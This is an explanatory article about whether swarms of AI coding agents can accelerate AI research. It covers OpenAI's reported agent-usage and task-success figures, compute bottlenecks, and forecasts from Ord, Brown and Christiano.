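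Kirgis and colleagues blame several weaknesses in the agents, which misjudged what a publishable result requires, drifted from their instructions, responded unimaginatively when an experiment's design turned out to be flawed, and were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working. Running agents in parallel might help with the last weakness, because some could try different approaches from the start. But if every copy has the same poor idea of what counts as a good result, a larger team will just produce more rejected papers. The study covers only two papers, though, and the agents might have done better on other questions.

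Ord had drawn a similar distinction in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Current models may manage research made up of many small improvements to a measured score, but Ord hadn't seen them produce rare ideas such as connectionism, the approach behind today's neural networks. If progress needs many such ideas, faster coding won't remove the main bottleneck. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible.

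OpenAI's agents proved an important new theorem two months later, but they had a precisely stated problem and Lean to check the final proof. An AI researcher usually has to decide which problem is worth stating.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on its own use of agents. The September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical researcher's use of agents had risen 124-fold since December. Naam contrasts this with the number of experiments per researcher, which rose much less, to 1.6 times the earlier number.

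Those two numbers shouldn't be treated as input and output, which would give an exponent of only about 0.1, because a token spent on research doesn't have to lead to another experiment. Agents also watch training runs, answer technical questions and analyse results, and researchers may be running larger or better experiments instead of more of them. The increase also can't all be attributed to agents, since OpenAI's computing power grew significantly over the same period.

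Success rates say more about what the agents can do. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help. In March the figure was 23 percent. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
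|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the findings. Part of the improvement since March may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

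People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers in charge of the first stage of training said every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

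It is harder to tell how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. The Russian account gives one relevant figure. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's own estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year.

The difference is smaller than simple arithmetic would suggest. If an agent-day were worth as much as a human day, 3.1 agent-days per human day would make the research workforce 4.1 times as large. With λ at 0.6, research would go 2.3 times as fast. Either an agent-day is worth much less than a human day, or something other than labour is holding research back. The index is weak evidence about which explanation is right, because the two estimates cover different periods and models, and most of OpenAI's period came before its heaviest use of agents.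 Improvements made with those agents may also take months to reach a finished model.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's people and, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. A team with 60 percent of its people would work at 60 percent of its former pace if λ were 1, and at 74 percent if λ were 0.6. That would imply the staff think agents make their teams 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. Because the questions were hypothetical, the answers are better evidence of how much researchers value agents than of how much agents contribute.

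### Agents and experiments need the same chips

The survey also suggests that computing power is scarcer than labour, because the staff were willing to give up a smaller share of it. This matters for forecasts that multiply researchers but not chips. Suppose a laboratory's researchers can prepare 60 experiments a day and its chips can run 100. If agents double the number prepared to 120, the laboratory can run only 100 of them, about 1.7 times as many as before. Further agents can then help only by choosing better experiments or making each one use less computing power.

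The experiments with AIRA2 couldn't detect this limit, because each added agent came with another graphics processor. Most models of an intelligence explosion cover a harder case, in which the number of chips stays fixed and the agents have to share them with the experiments.

That competition has already begun. In an announcement quoted in thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI said that the share of research computing spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again.

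In August, after OpenAI had tightened security around its Astra model, the number of processors assigned to one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Experiments on other models quickly took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. OpenAI evidently had plenty of experiments waiting, as one would expect if computing power limits research more than labour does.

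Agents can ease this limit by finding faults before a training run starts, stopping failing runs early, or writing code that does the same calculation on fewer chips. OpenAI's agents already succeed at most monitoring tasks. But some experiments still take weeks, no matter how many agents a laboratory runs. Trammell notes that extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening any one experiment requires an advance such as faster chips.

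### A threefold speed-up

Understanding AI reports that Brown doesn't expect swarms to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but hasn't ruled out a threefold speed-up. Ord's estimate is consistent with both judgements. With λ at 0.6, a threefold speed-up takes about 6 times as much labour, and a hundredfold speed-up about 2,150 times as much. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need the equivalent of about 6,200 researchers for the first and 2.2 million for the second. OpenAI has already run 10,000 agents at once on one problem, so the threefold speed-up looks feasible if agents can do a researcher's job and there are enough chips for their experiments.

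Others expect more. Christiano (2026), a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, predicts in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that AI capabilities will improve much faster within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster.

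Naam's evidence concerns adding copies of today's models, so it doesn't refute that forecast. Christiano expects the agents to become better and faster as well as more numerous. Better agents might supply the ideas that today's copies lack, and faster ones would reason more quickly, though they would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

Even a threefold speed-up would be a large change. A laboratory would make a year's progress in four months, and if its next model were better at research, the next year's worth of progress might take even less time.
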